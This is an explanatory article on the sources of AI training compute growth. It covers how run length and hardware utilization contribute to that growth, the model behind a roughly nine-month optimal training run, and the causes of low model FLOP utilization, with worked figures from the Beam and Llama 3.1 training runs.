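# Limits on run length and hardware utilization as sources of AI training compute growth

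## What training compute is made of, and what a ceiling on one factor means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Researchers track training compute because it correlates with what models can do. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI models, calls compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. It attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models in the decade up to 2024 to increases in scale.

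Training compute for frontier models, the largest of their day, has grown very fast. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020. xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six, and that compute for frontier models of all kinds has grown closer to fourfold a year since 2018.

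Developers have increased training compute partly by buying more and faster chips and partly by running them for longer. A company with enough money can double its number of chips next year and again the year after, but it can't keep doubling the length of its training runs for long, because a run would eventually outlast the usefulness of the model.

### The four factors

There are two ways to work out a model's training compute, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give both in their summary of Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One is to count the operations that the model's design requires. The other starts from the hardware:

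**training compute = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × run length × utilization**

Peak throughput is the chip's FLOP/s as stated by its maker. Run length is the wall-clock time from the start of the run to its end. Utilization is the fraction of peak throughput that the run uses for useful arithmetic. The standard measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines as the observed model FLOP/s divided by the combined peak FLOP/s of all the chips.

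The numerator of MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model's architecture requires. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, which keeps the chips busy but adds nothing to MFU. MFU is therefore a stricter measure than the "GPU utilization" shown on a monitoring screen. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that when chips are waiting for data from memory, GPU utilization may stay high while MFU drops.

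The peak also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8. A run that delivers 400 useful TFLOP/s per chip therefore has a utilization of about 40 percent relative to the BF16 peak or 20 percent relative to the FP8 peak. The training compute comes out the same either way, as long as utilization is multiplied by the same peak used to calculate it. Utilization figures from different papers can't be compared without checking which peak each paper used.

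### One run worked through

Reflection, a developer of open models, published enough about its language model Beam to fill in every term. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips. The developers assume a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip.

- Together the chips had a peak of 6,144 × $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ = $1.38 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s.
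- 21.9 days is 1.89 million seconds, so at full peak without a pause they would have done $2.62 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.
- MFU was 21 percent in steady running and 18 percent on average, because the system took a while to get back up to speed after each restart.
- The 18 percent covers only the time when training steps were running. The run stopped and recovered 103 times, and only 77.0 percent of the wall-clock time went into steps that survived into the final model. Reflection calls this share goodput.

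Multiplying it all out gives $2.62 \times 10^{25}$ × 0.18 × 0.77, or about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

The other method provides a check. Training takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number in the model) for each token (word or piece of a word), two on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so this method gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The two results differ by about 8 percent, which is too much to be explained by rounding in the 18 percent figure. The cluster spent 1.7 of the 21.9 days on other work. Applying the 77 percent figure to the remaining 20.2 days would make the two results agree almost exactly, but the report's table pairs that figure with the full 21.9 days.

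Beam's chips delivered about 13 percent of their peak over the full calendar length of the run, compared with a headline MFU of 21 percent. The identity holds exactly only if utilization is averaged over the same calendar time used to measure run length, including downtime.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run was larger and older. It used up to 16,384 H100 chips and a total of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with an MFU of 38 to 43 percent and more than 90 percent effective training time, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which includes Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. If all of those hours were on 16,384 chips, the run lasted 78 days and the chips averaged about 35 percent of peak.

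| | Beam | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,144 | up to 16,384 |
| Peak per chip, BF16 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Run length | 21.9 days | about 78 days |
| Utilization over the whole clock | about 13% | about 35% |
| Useful throughput per chip | about 290 TFLOP/s | about 340 TFLOP/s |
| Training compute | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

The fifth row is surprising because Beam's chips did less useful arithmetic per second than Llama's, despite having more than twice the peak speed. The comparison isn't clean, since Beam is a sparse model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, and Llama is a dense one, which uses all of them. Still, lower utilization can offset the gain in training compute from a higher peak, so the four factors are not fully independent.

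### Where the growth since 2018 came from

Epoch AI used this identity to break down past growth. It started from its dataset of notable models, removed those fine-tuned from an existing base model, and kept only models that ranked among the top ten by training compute when they came out. It then removed models from before 2018, which left 63.

The starting year was chosen because Epoch AI had earlier found that frontier growth slowed around then, to about 4.2x a year, so a single trend through the whole 2010s would average over two different periods. That finding is somewhat sensitive to which systems are included. It leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their day, and including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3x a year.

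Epoch then fitted an exponential trend to each factor, meaning a straight line through the logarithm of the quantity against time. The last two columns here are calculated from Epoch's rates.

| | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
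| Run length | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| The three rates multiplied | 3.65x | | 1.294 | |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74–4.62 | 1.428 | |

Growth rates multiply, so each factor's share of the total has to be calculated from logarithms, which add. The natural logarithm of run length's growth rate, 1.53, is 0.425, and that of the combined rate, 3.65, is 1.294. Longer runs therefore supplied about a third of the growth, or about one of every three orders of magnitude that the three factors added. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

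Run length has accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, give or take a few percentage points. If run length grew at the low end of its range and the other factors at their medians, its share would be 27 percent; at the high end it would be 38 percent. The choice of models also matters a little. When Epoch AI looked only at the top five models instead of the top ten, the number of chips accounted for a median of 48 percent of the growth instead of 40 percent. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that run length has grown more slowly of late, by about 1.4x a year since 2020 among frontier language models.

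The three rates multiply to 3.65, while the directly fitted total is 4.17, because each trend line is fitted to a different subset of the 63 models. Some developers publish a chip count without a run length, and others do the reverse. If Epoch had known the chip type, chip count and run length for every model, the rates would multiply exactly to the total, because the least-squares slopes of the three logarithms add up to the slope of their sum when all are fitted to the same models. For the models where it had all three quantities, Epoch multiplied them model by model and found that the product grew by 4.27x a year, with no statistically significant difference from 4.17.

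The table omits utilization. Epoch left it out because the data were poor, with estimates for only 22 models, and the upward trend was slight, at 1.1x a year.

### What happens when one factor stops

A quantity's headroom, M, is the largest factor by which it can still rise. Over n years, the quantity can contribute at most a factor of $M^{1/n}$ a year on average, since $M^{1/n}$ multiplied by itself n times gives M. This tends to 1, or no growth, as n gets larger. A quantity without a nearby ceiling that grows by 1.69x a year can still contribute 1.69x in the tenth year.

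If run length can only triple from here, it can contribute at most an average of 1.73x a year to training compute growth over two years, 1.25x over five years, and 1.12x over ten.

In practice developers would not spread it evenly. At the historical 1.53x a year they would use up the tripling in about two years and seven months, and until then total growth would look perfectly normal. Then it would drop from 3.65x a year to 2.38x, assuming that chip numbers and chip throughput kept their old pace. A tenfold increase in training compute would take 32 months instead of 21. After ten years compute would have risen about 18,000-fold, against about 415,000-fold if runs had gone on lengthening throughout. (That last case is absurd, of course: run length would have grown seventyfold, and a three-month run would have become one of more than seventeen years.)

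A ceiling on run length does not stop compute from growing, and 18,000-fold growth in ten years is still enormous. Whether the headroom is twofold, threefold or fivefold mostly affects when growth slows. At 1.53x a year, each doubling of the headroom postpones the slowdown by only about 20 months. Even if run length could rise tenfold instead of threefold, it would contribute at most 1.26x a year on average over a decade.

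The four factors have different kinds of limits. Utilization has one by definition, since useful arithmetic cannot exceed 100 percent of the chip's peak in the format it is using. Any limit on run length is economic, since a five-year run is physically possible but may be a bad idea. The number of chips and their throughput have no comparable cap nearby, but money, electricity and manufacturing capacity constrain both, and they may not keep growing at their past rates.

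On one view, longer runs and higher utilization can add only a limited amount of training compute, after which growth has to come from more chips and more money alone. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that a run of more than 14 to 15 months loses out to one that starts later with better hardware and algorithms. With newer inputs, Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. If utilization cannot rise much in practice either, the two factors together can increase compute only a few-fold more.

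Others think the ceiling on run length is soft. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* challenges the model behind it on empirical grounds. Epoch itself grants that, with engineering effort, developers can add newly acquired chips to a run already under way, which removes one of the original reasons for keeping runs short.

The remaining answer is to accept the ceilings and look for compute elsewhere. A developer can give a larger share of the chips it already owns to a single final training run (the run that produces a released model), leaving fewer for experiments and other uses. It can also train in a format with fewer bits per number, which raises the same chip's peak throughput. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes pretraining in 4-bit formats, which use a quarter as many bits as BF16.

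## The case for a limit of about nine months on training runs

A developer that wants a model finished by a certain date has to decide when to start training it. Starting later lets the developer buy better chips and use better training methods, but leaves fewer months for training. The nine-month limit comes from Sevilla and colleagues' small mathematical model of this tradeoff.

### Why the best length is 1/g

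Suppose the developer has a fixed sum of money, has to finish at time $T$, and buys all its chips on the day it starts, $S$. Let $H(t)$ be price-performance at time $t$, the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. The run lasts $T-S$, so by the deadline each dollar has yielded

$$F = H(S)\,(T-S).$$

Utilization would multiply this by a constant, which has no effect on the best starting date.

Price-performance grows exponentially, $H(t) = H_0 e^{gt}$. The rate $g$ is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 1.35x a year means $g = 0.30$. To find the best starting date, differentiate $F$ with respect to $S$:

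$$\frac{dF}{dS} = H(S)\,[\,g\,(T-S) - 1\,].$$

This is zero when $T-S = 1/g$. If the run is longer, the bracket is positive, so starting later would yield more compute. If the run is shorter, the bracket is negative, so starting earlier would yield more.

The same result can be reached without calculus. If a developer delays a run of $L$ days by one day, it loses one day of computing, a fraction $1/L$ of the total, but the chips improve by a fraction $g$. Waiting is worthwhile as long as $g$ is larger than $1/L$.

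The best length for a run depends only on the pace of improvement, $g$, and not on the budget or the deadline. A $10 million run and a $10 billion run have the same best length, as do a run due in 2027 and one due in 2035, provided that $g$ stays the same. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.46 years. That makes $g$ about 0.281 and the best length about 3.6 years, far longer than any frontier run.

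Sevilla and colleagues argue that the limit applies even though developers often have no fixed deadline. Many developers start runs at different times, they say, so among the models released in any given quarter, the one with the most compute will come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. A developer that trains for much longer than $1/g$ will lose to a rival with the same budget that started later and finished on the same day, whether or not either was aiming for that day. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* criticizes the model but accepts that it can plausibly serve as an upper bound. The post notes that a developer that also cares about releasing the model early would choose a shorter run than one that cares only about compute per dollar.

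### The same result in 1999

The idea is older than large AI training runs. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory asked when it is worth delaying a long calculation. The paper is partly a joke, and they call the delay "slacking", but the mathematics is sound.

They set the problem up the other way round. The researcher has a fixed amount of work, which would take $N$ months on today's machine, and wants to finish it as soon as possible. Their version of Moore's law doubles the computing power available at a given price every 18 months. A researcher who waits $s$ months and then buys a machine will finish after

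$$t = s + N \cdot 2^{-s/18}$$

months. The second term is the time spent computing. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, after the best possible delay, this term equals $18/\ln 2$, or 26 months, however large the job was to begin with. Since $g$ here is $\ln 2/18$ per month, 26 months is $1/g$ again. Fixing the work and minimizing the finishing time leads to the same run length as fixing the finishing time and maximizing the work.

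In one of their examples, a job would take 41.2 months on current hardware. If the researcher instead waits a year, buys a new computer, and runs the job on it for 26 months, the job finishes after 38 months, more than three months sooner. A job that would take less than 26 months on current hardware should start immediately.

The rule saw some use in astronomy. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites it just after describing how quickly a purpose-built parallel computer had become outdated. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since the computer was finished, and 16 new processors could do the same work. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument for waiting, with the same constant of about 26 months, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. When it does, $g$ will fall and $1/g$ will rise. If nothing improved, this argument would give no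 reason to keep a run short.

The astronomers considered only improvements in hardware. For AI, these alone give a limit of 3.6 years, which is longer than the astronomers' limit because the price-performance of AI chips has improved more slowly than in the version of Moore's law they used. For the limit to fall to nine months, something besides hardware must also improve while the developer waits.

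### Algorithms, budgets and chips added along the way

Training methods improve too. Sevilla and colleagues therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method. They assume that the developer more or less fixes its method on the first day and keeps it for the whole run. If efficiency grows at a rate $g_S$ and price-performance at a rate $g_H$, effective compute per dollar is proportional to $e^{(g_H+g_S)S}(T-S)$. This expression has the same form as before, so the best length is $1/(g_H+g_S)$. For $g_S$ they use Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, which is 1.7x a year, or a rate of 0.541. The two rates add up to 0.822, and the best length drops to 1.2 years.

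A developer that waits can also have more money to spend. If it has to commit its whole budget on the first day, the growth rate of its budget, $g_I$, is added to the other rates in the sum. Sevilla and colleagues estimated $g_I$ by subtraction. Compute in large training runs had doubled every 6.3 months, a rate of 1.31 a year. Subtracting 0.281 for better chips leaves 1.03, which means that budgets grew about 2.8-fold a year. This estimate is probably too high because it attributes all the remaining growth to budgets, although some of it came from longer runs. Sevilla and colleagues knew this and thought the effect was small, but Epoch AI later attributed about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

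Their corrected table has these results:

| What improves while the developer waits | Can it add chips mid-run? | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | makes no difference | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | makes no difference | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | no | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | no | 6.5 months |

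The second row needs explaining, since budget growth seems to have no effect there. Suppose the developer spends what it has on the first day and then buys more chips as more money comes in. With $I(t)$ for the money available by time $t$, total compute by the deadline is

$$F = H(S)\,I(S)\,(T-S) + \int_S^T H(u)\,I'(u)\,(T-u)\,du.$$

The first term is the output of the original chips, and the integral is the output of the chips that join later. Sevilla and colleagues call this "hardware swapping", but in the formula the old chips keep running alongside the new ones. The developer no longer has to wait to benefit from next year's money, because it can spend that money on a run already under way. The terms in $g_I$ cancel when the formula is differentiated, and the best length goes back to $1/g_H$.

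The cancellation fails once algorithms improve as well. Epoch added this case to the report in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. The whole formula for $F$ now has a factor in front for the efficiency of the method on the starting date. With $r$ standing for the sum $g_H+g_I$, the best length $L$ is the solution of

$$r\,(r+g_S)\,g_H L + g_S\,g_I\,(e^{rL}-1) = r^2.$$

The equation includes both simpler cases, since it reduces to $L = 1/g_H$ when $g_S$ is zero and to $L = 1/(g_H+g_S)$ when $g_I$ is zero. In general it has no algebraic solution, but it is easy to solve numerically, and the 2022 rates give $L$ = 10.2 months.

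Budget growth matters because a developer can add chips during a run but can't change the training method. If money keeps coming in, chips bought partway through do a good part of the computing, and they have to use the method chosen on the first day. By starting a month later, the developer gets a better method for every chip, including those it hasn't bought yet, and loses only a month's work from the chips it could have afforded at the beginning.

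The 14 to 15 months in the report's summary is the 1.2 years in the third row, which assumes a fixed budget. The summary also applies that figure to developers that can upgrade their hardware during training, on the reasoning that adding chips removes the effect of rising budgets. The May 2026 equation gives 10.2 months for those developers. Parts of the report's text also still give limits of 2.5 or 3 months for the shortest case, which come from mistakenly using 3.84 instead of 1.03 for budget growth in the sum. Epoch corrected that mistake in the calculation in June 2023.

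Sevilla and colleagues expected their numbers to be too high, for several reasons. Nobody knows exactly how fast chips and methods will improve, and investors avoid locking up capital in one long project when the future is uncertain. Developers that rent chips have an incentive to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train very briefly on many more chips. (Sevilla and colleagues did not study renting in much depth because they were interested in the largest models.) Hardware also breaks. Meta's logbook for OPT, an earlier language model, describes so many failures that engineers couldn't train continuously for more than a day or two on a cluster of 128 nodes. This last reason looks weaker now than in 2022, since most of the time in Beam's run contributed to the final model even though the run stopped several times a day.

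### The limit with newer growth rates

The figure of about nine months comes from a 2025 update, in which Epoch AI took the version with improving chips and algorithms and put in newer estimates. Algorithmic progress was now 3x a year, up from 1.7x, and price-performance grew by 1.35x a year:

$$L = \frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} = \frac{1}{1.099 + 0.300} = 0.715 \text{ years} = 8.6 \text{ months}.$$

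The confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Algorithmic progress supplies nearly four fifths of the denominator. If only chips improved, the same price-performance figure would allow a run of 3.3 years. Algorithmic progress also accounts for most of the uncertainty. Epoch's interval for it is 2x to 6x a year, which takes the limit from 12.1 months to 5.7 if price-performance is held at 1.35x. The interval for price-performance is 1.25x to 1.47x, which only moves the limit from 9.1 months to 8.1. An earlier update of the same version of the model, in *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, used algorithmic progress that works out to about 2.5x a year and gave a limit of just under ten months.

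The nine-month limit therefore rests mostly on how fast training methods improve, and on the assumption that developers can't apply the improvements to a run that has already started. Critics of the model dispute that assumption. If progress in algorithms is slow, or if developers can apply much of it mid-run, the limit would be longer whatever happens to chips.

More recent data on chips shorten the limit only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Using 1.49x in place of 1.35x gives 8.0 months. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The formula would give 10.4 months if the first pace were permanent and 6.7 months if the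 second were. Epoch doesn't expect a stepwise version of the model to change the conclusion much, and these figures support that, because the two results differ by less than four months despite the large difference in pace.

How much does a developer lose by missing the best length? For a fixed budget and a fixed finishing date, a run of length $L$ gets a fraction $gLe^{1-gL}$ of the most effective compute it could have had. With the 2025 rates, this works out as follows:

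| Run length | Effective compute, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Effective compute varies very little near the 8.6-month optimum. A year-long run yields only 6 percent less than the maximum, so a developer with another reason to train for a year would lose little by doing so. A two-year run, however, yields less than half the maximum. Calling 8.6 months a "limit" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model gives strong reasons to avoid two-year runs but only weak ones to avoid year-long runs.

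The table also shows that effective compute grows less than run length. Extending a run from three months to 8.6 makes it almost 2.9 times as long. But if the finishing date stays the same, the run has to start more than five months earlier, with older chips and an older method, so effective compute rises by only about half.

Epoch left budget growth out of the 2025 update, reasoning that developers can now add chips mid-run. But its May 2026 equation shows that the effect of budget growth disappears only if algorithms don't improve. Epoch estimates that spending on training large models grows by 2.4x a year. With that rate and the 3x and 1.35x from the 2025 update, the equation gives 6.9 months. Epoch has not published this figure. Like the other results in the last column below, it comes from solving the equation numerically with Epoch's rates.

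| Version of the model | With 2022 rates | With newer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Growing budget, chips added mid-run | 10.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Growing budget, all spent on the first day | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |

The 2.4x isn't quite the right input, because Epoch spreads the cost of a cluster over the training period, so a longer run on the same cluster counts as more spending. Runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year. Dividing that out leaves growth of about 1.7x a year in what developers spend on the clusters themselves, and the equation then gives 7.4 months. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which models the gap between the best AI models and those trained on a small fixed budget, has a higher estimate. It divides fivefold growth in compute by 1.4x growth in hardware to get investment growth of 3.57x a year, which lowers the result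 to 6.3 months. The budget figure evidently matters much less than the estimate of algorithmic progress.

The middle row is the most realistic of the three for a frontier developer, since funding keeps arriving and Epoch believes that new chips can join a run. Seven months is therefore a better estimate than nine under the same assumptions. But the difference matters little, because the curve is so flat and the interval for algorithmic progress is so wide.

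### Competition and the release date

The model fixes the finishing date and calculates how long before it the run should start. A developer whose run is already under way must instead decide whether to stop and release the trained system or keep training. Each extra month of training also delays release by a month, during which customers use competitors' systems.

Leads at the frontier have become short. Epoch AI tracked them in 2026 with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of language model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4 was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*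 presents this as a sign of much fiercer competition, with each new leader arriving sooner but improving on the last by less.

At that pace, a developer that starts a nine-month run can expect the top spot to change hands five or six times before the run finishes. Extending the run also brings diminishing returns. If the cluster stays the same size, seven more weeks add about 18 percent to the compute of a nine-month run. Compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, or 24 percent in seven weeks, so the extended run would produce a larger model that is still smaller relative to the frontier. At these rates, the run's compute and frontier compute grow equally fast when the run is about seven and a half months old.

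That is close to the other estimates, but the agreement is weak evidence. The fivefold trend is an average over many developers and includes growth from longer runs. It also leaves out algorithmic progress, and including it would make the break-even point earlier.

The seven-week figure is itself a flawed guide to run length. Epoch tracked the leading model rather than the leading company. In December 2024, o1 took the lead from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had held it for 96 days, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and it says that several leads would lengthen moderately under a stricter test.

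More importantly, a short lead doesn't require a short run. Epoch recorded release dates, and a model that led for seven weeks may have trained for one month or for six. A developer with enough chips can also use some of them for a long run while it releases models from shorter runs on the rest. Competition puts the most pressure on a developer that has only one large cluster and has to choose between a long run and a release.

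## The case that utilization stays far below 100 percent

Utilization, like run length, has a ceiling. Reaching 100 percent would multiply the effective compute of a run at 40 percent by 2.5 and that of a run at 20 percent by five, but the practical ceiling is well below 100 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building AI systems, recommends aiming for an MFU above 40 percent in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B roughly met that target, and Reflection's Beam reached about half of it.

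The gap comes from several modest losses that multiply. A run that loses 20 percent to each of three causes ends up at 51 percent utilization.

### Losses within a training step

A chip's stated peak is hard to reach because chips slow down when they get hot, and a training run keeps them hot for weeks. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) lowered the clock speeds in their simulations to account for this slowdown, based on their own experiments with each chip.

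Some stated peaks don't apply to ordinary training. NVIDIA advertises 360,000 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 5,000 TFLOP/s per chip. That figure assumes matrices in which two of every four entries are zero, so *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* halves it to 2,500. The higher peak doesn't apply to sparse models like Beam either. These models send each token to only a few of their many separate blocks, called experts, but as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out, this doesn't put zeros in the experts' matrices.

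Memory traffic also lowers utilization. To multiply two matrices, a chip has to read both from memory and write the result back. For square matrices with $d$ rows, that takes about $2d^3$ operations but only about $3d^2$ reads and writes, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, published by Epoch AI. Memory traffic therefore takes longer than arithmetic when the matrices are small. In 8-bit format, an H100 can do about 299 multiply-and-add steps in the time it takes to move one byte, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that square matrices need about 896 rows for arithmetic and memory traffic to take equal time. The matrices in large models are much bigger than that, but a training run splits them among many chips, and the pieces get smaller as the number of chips grows.

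The chips also have to exchange results. If each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different text, the groups have to combine their corrections before every update, and each copy receives about two numbers per parameter. If several chips share a single matrix multiplication, they have to exchange partial results after every one or two multiplications. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the communication overhead is roughly 10 to 15 percent for 64 chips that split the model's parameters among them, and assigning a job to random machines in a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

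Developers try to run communication and arithmetic at the same time so that communication adds less to training time, but small details can prevent this. When Reflection pretrained Beam, a minor normalization routine took up so many of each chip's processing units that the communication running alongside it stalled. Switching to a different version of the routine cut the time per step by 10 percent.

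Large runs often place different layers of the model on different chips, so that data passes through them as on an assembly line. The last chips in the line have nothing to do at the start of each step, and the first have gaps to wait through before the work comes back to them. To shorten the wait, developers cut each batch into pieces and feed them in one after another. With $p$ stages and $m$ pieces, the idle share of the time is

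$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}.$$

With four stages and a batch cut into 12 pieces, the idle share is 3/15, or 20 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates 15 to 25 percent for four stages, which corresponds to between 9 and 17 pieces. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces idle time but makes the matrices smaller, which increases memory traffic. Better schedules avoid some of this tradeoff. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe one that eliminates idle time, but it needs at least $2p-1$ pieces and about twice as much memory.

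Recomputing intermediate results to save memory also takes time. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Hardware FLOPs utilization counts all eight, while MFU counts only six, so a run with a hardware utilization of 48 percent would have an MFU of 36 percent. Beam's pretraining needed no recomputation, but its reinforcement learning on long texts recomputed everything.

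Sparse models can also lose utilization to uneven load, because a step can't finish until the busiest chip has. If that chip has 1.3 times the average load, the average chip is idle 23 percent of the time. Developers adjust the routing of tokens to prevent this. By the end of Beam's pretraining, the busiest expert in a layer had on average only 1.04 times its even share, so uneven load explains little of Beam's low MFU. Small matrices are a more likely cause. Beam sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the average expert receives only one token in 32 and does less arithmetic for each byte it moves.

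### Failures and restarts

Neither MFU nor hardware utilization covers the time when no training step is running. The chips in a large run work in lockstep, so one broken chip usually stops all of them. Developers limit the damage by regularly saving the state of the model, which is called checkpointing. Suppose that saving takes a time $c$, that the chips save after every interval $t$, and that each of $g$ chips fails at a rate $\lambda$. The share of time lost is then

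$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{g\lambda t}{2}.$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the time spent redoing lost work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2c/(g\lambda)}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2cg\lambda}$.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applies this formula to Llama 3.1 405B. Meta recorded 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one about every 50,000 chip-hours and every three hours for the whole cluster. The model's state took up 4,860 GB, and Meta's storage could write 2,000 GB a second, so each save took 2.43 seconds. The best interval between saves is therefore just under four minutes, and the loss is 2.1 percent, or about one percentage point of MFU.

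The 2.1 percent excludes restart time. Epoch estimates that reloading the saved state took about five minutes, which adds 2.8 percent at one failure every three hours, before counting any time spent finding the fault and replacing the hardware. The total is consistent with Meta's report of more than 90 percent effective training time.

The loss from saving and repeated work grows with the square root of the number of chips. With the same failure rate and save time, a million chips would lose about 16 percent. Epoch estimates that the chips could save to each other's memory, instead of to storage, in 0.32 seconds. That would cut the loss to about 6 percent. Epoch concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs. These figures support that conclusion, but they cover only saving and repeated work.

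Each of Beam's restarts wasted much more time, and they happened about once every 29,000 chip-hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median of 9.7 minutes from a failure to the next training step. After that, the chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of their normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had returned to its normal speed. Reflection puts the total time lost to a typical restart at about an hour.

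Much of this loss was avoidable. Reflection relaunched the run for the last fifth of the training steps with improved fault detection, different alert thresholds and a new checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent, which gives 26 percent more training from the same chips at the same MFU. But this last stretch took only 3.4 days, so the higher goodput may have been luck.

Reflection also kept eight of the 72 chips in each rack out of the run as spares and used them for less important work. MFU and goodput both exclude these chips, but Reflection still needed them.

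### Measured values

These are published results for training at scale, all relative to the BF16 peak:

| Run | Chip | Number of chips | Number format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | H100 | up to 16,384 | BF16 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | H100 | 1,024 | FP8 | 37% |
| Beam, steady pretraining | GB300 | 6,144 | BF16 | 21% |
| Beam, all executed pretraining steps | GB300 | 6,144 | BF16 | 18% |

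The second row comes from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which tests NVIDIA's training software on the sparse model DeepSeek-V3. It reports a throughput of 368 TFLOP/s per chip. That is 37 percent of the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, but only 19 percent of its FP8 peak. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* also measures 8-bit runs against the BF16 peak, so that results in different formats can be compared.

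The benchmark also forced every expert to take an equal share of the tokens, which a real run can't do. Its 37 percent utilization is therefore closer to what the software can achieve under good conditions than to what a developer should expect over a run of several weeks.

Beam's lower figures don't show that utilization is declining in general, since Beam and Llama differ in both design and hardware.

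The difference is expensive all the same. Beam's parameter and token counts put its pretraining at $3.34 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At its full BF16 peak, a GB300 does $8.1 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP an hour, so a perfectly efficient run would have taken about 413,000 chip-hours. At realistic levels of MFU it takes several times as long:

| MFU | Chip-hours | Days on 6,144 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2.29 million | 15.5 |
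| 21% | 1.96 million | 13.3 |
| 40% | 1.03 million | 7.0 |

These figures cover only time spent on useful training steps. With an MFU of 40 percent and the 92.3 percent goodput of its last stretch, Beam could have finished pretraining in under eight days instead of 21.9, but it is unclear whether such a sparse model can reach 40 percent MFU on 6,144 chips.

MFU fell further when Reflection moved to longer texts. In midtraining, the stage after pretraining, median MFU was 13.7 percent with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent with texts of up to 512,000.

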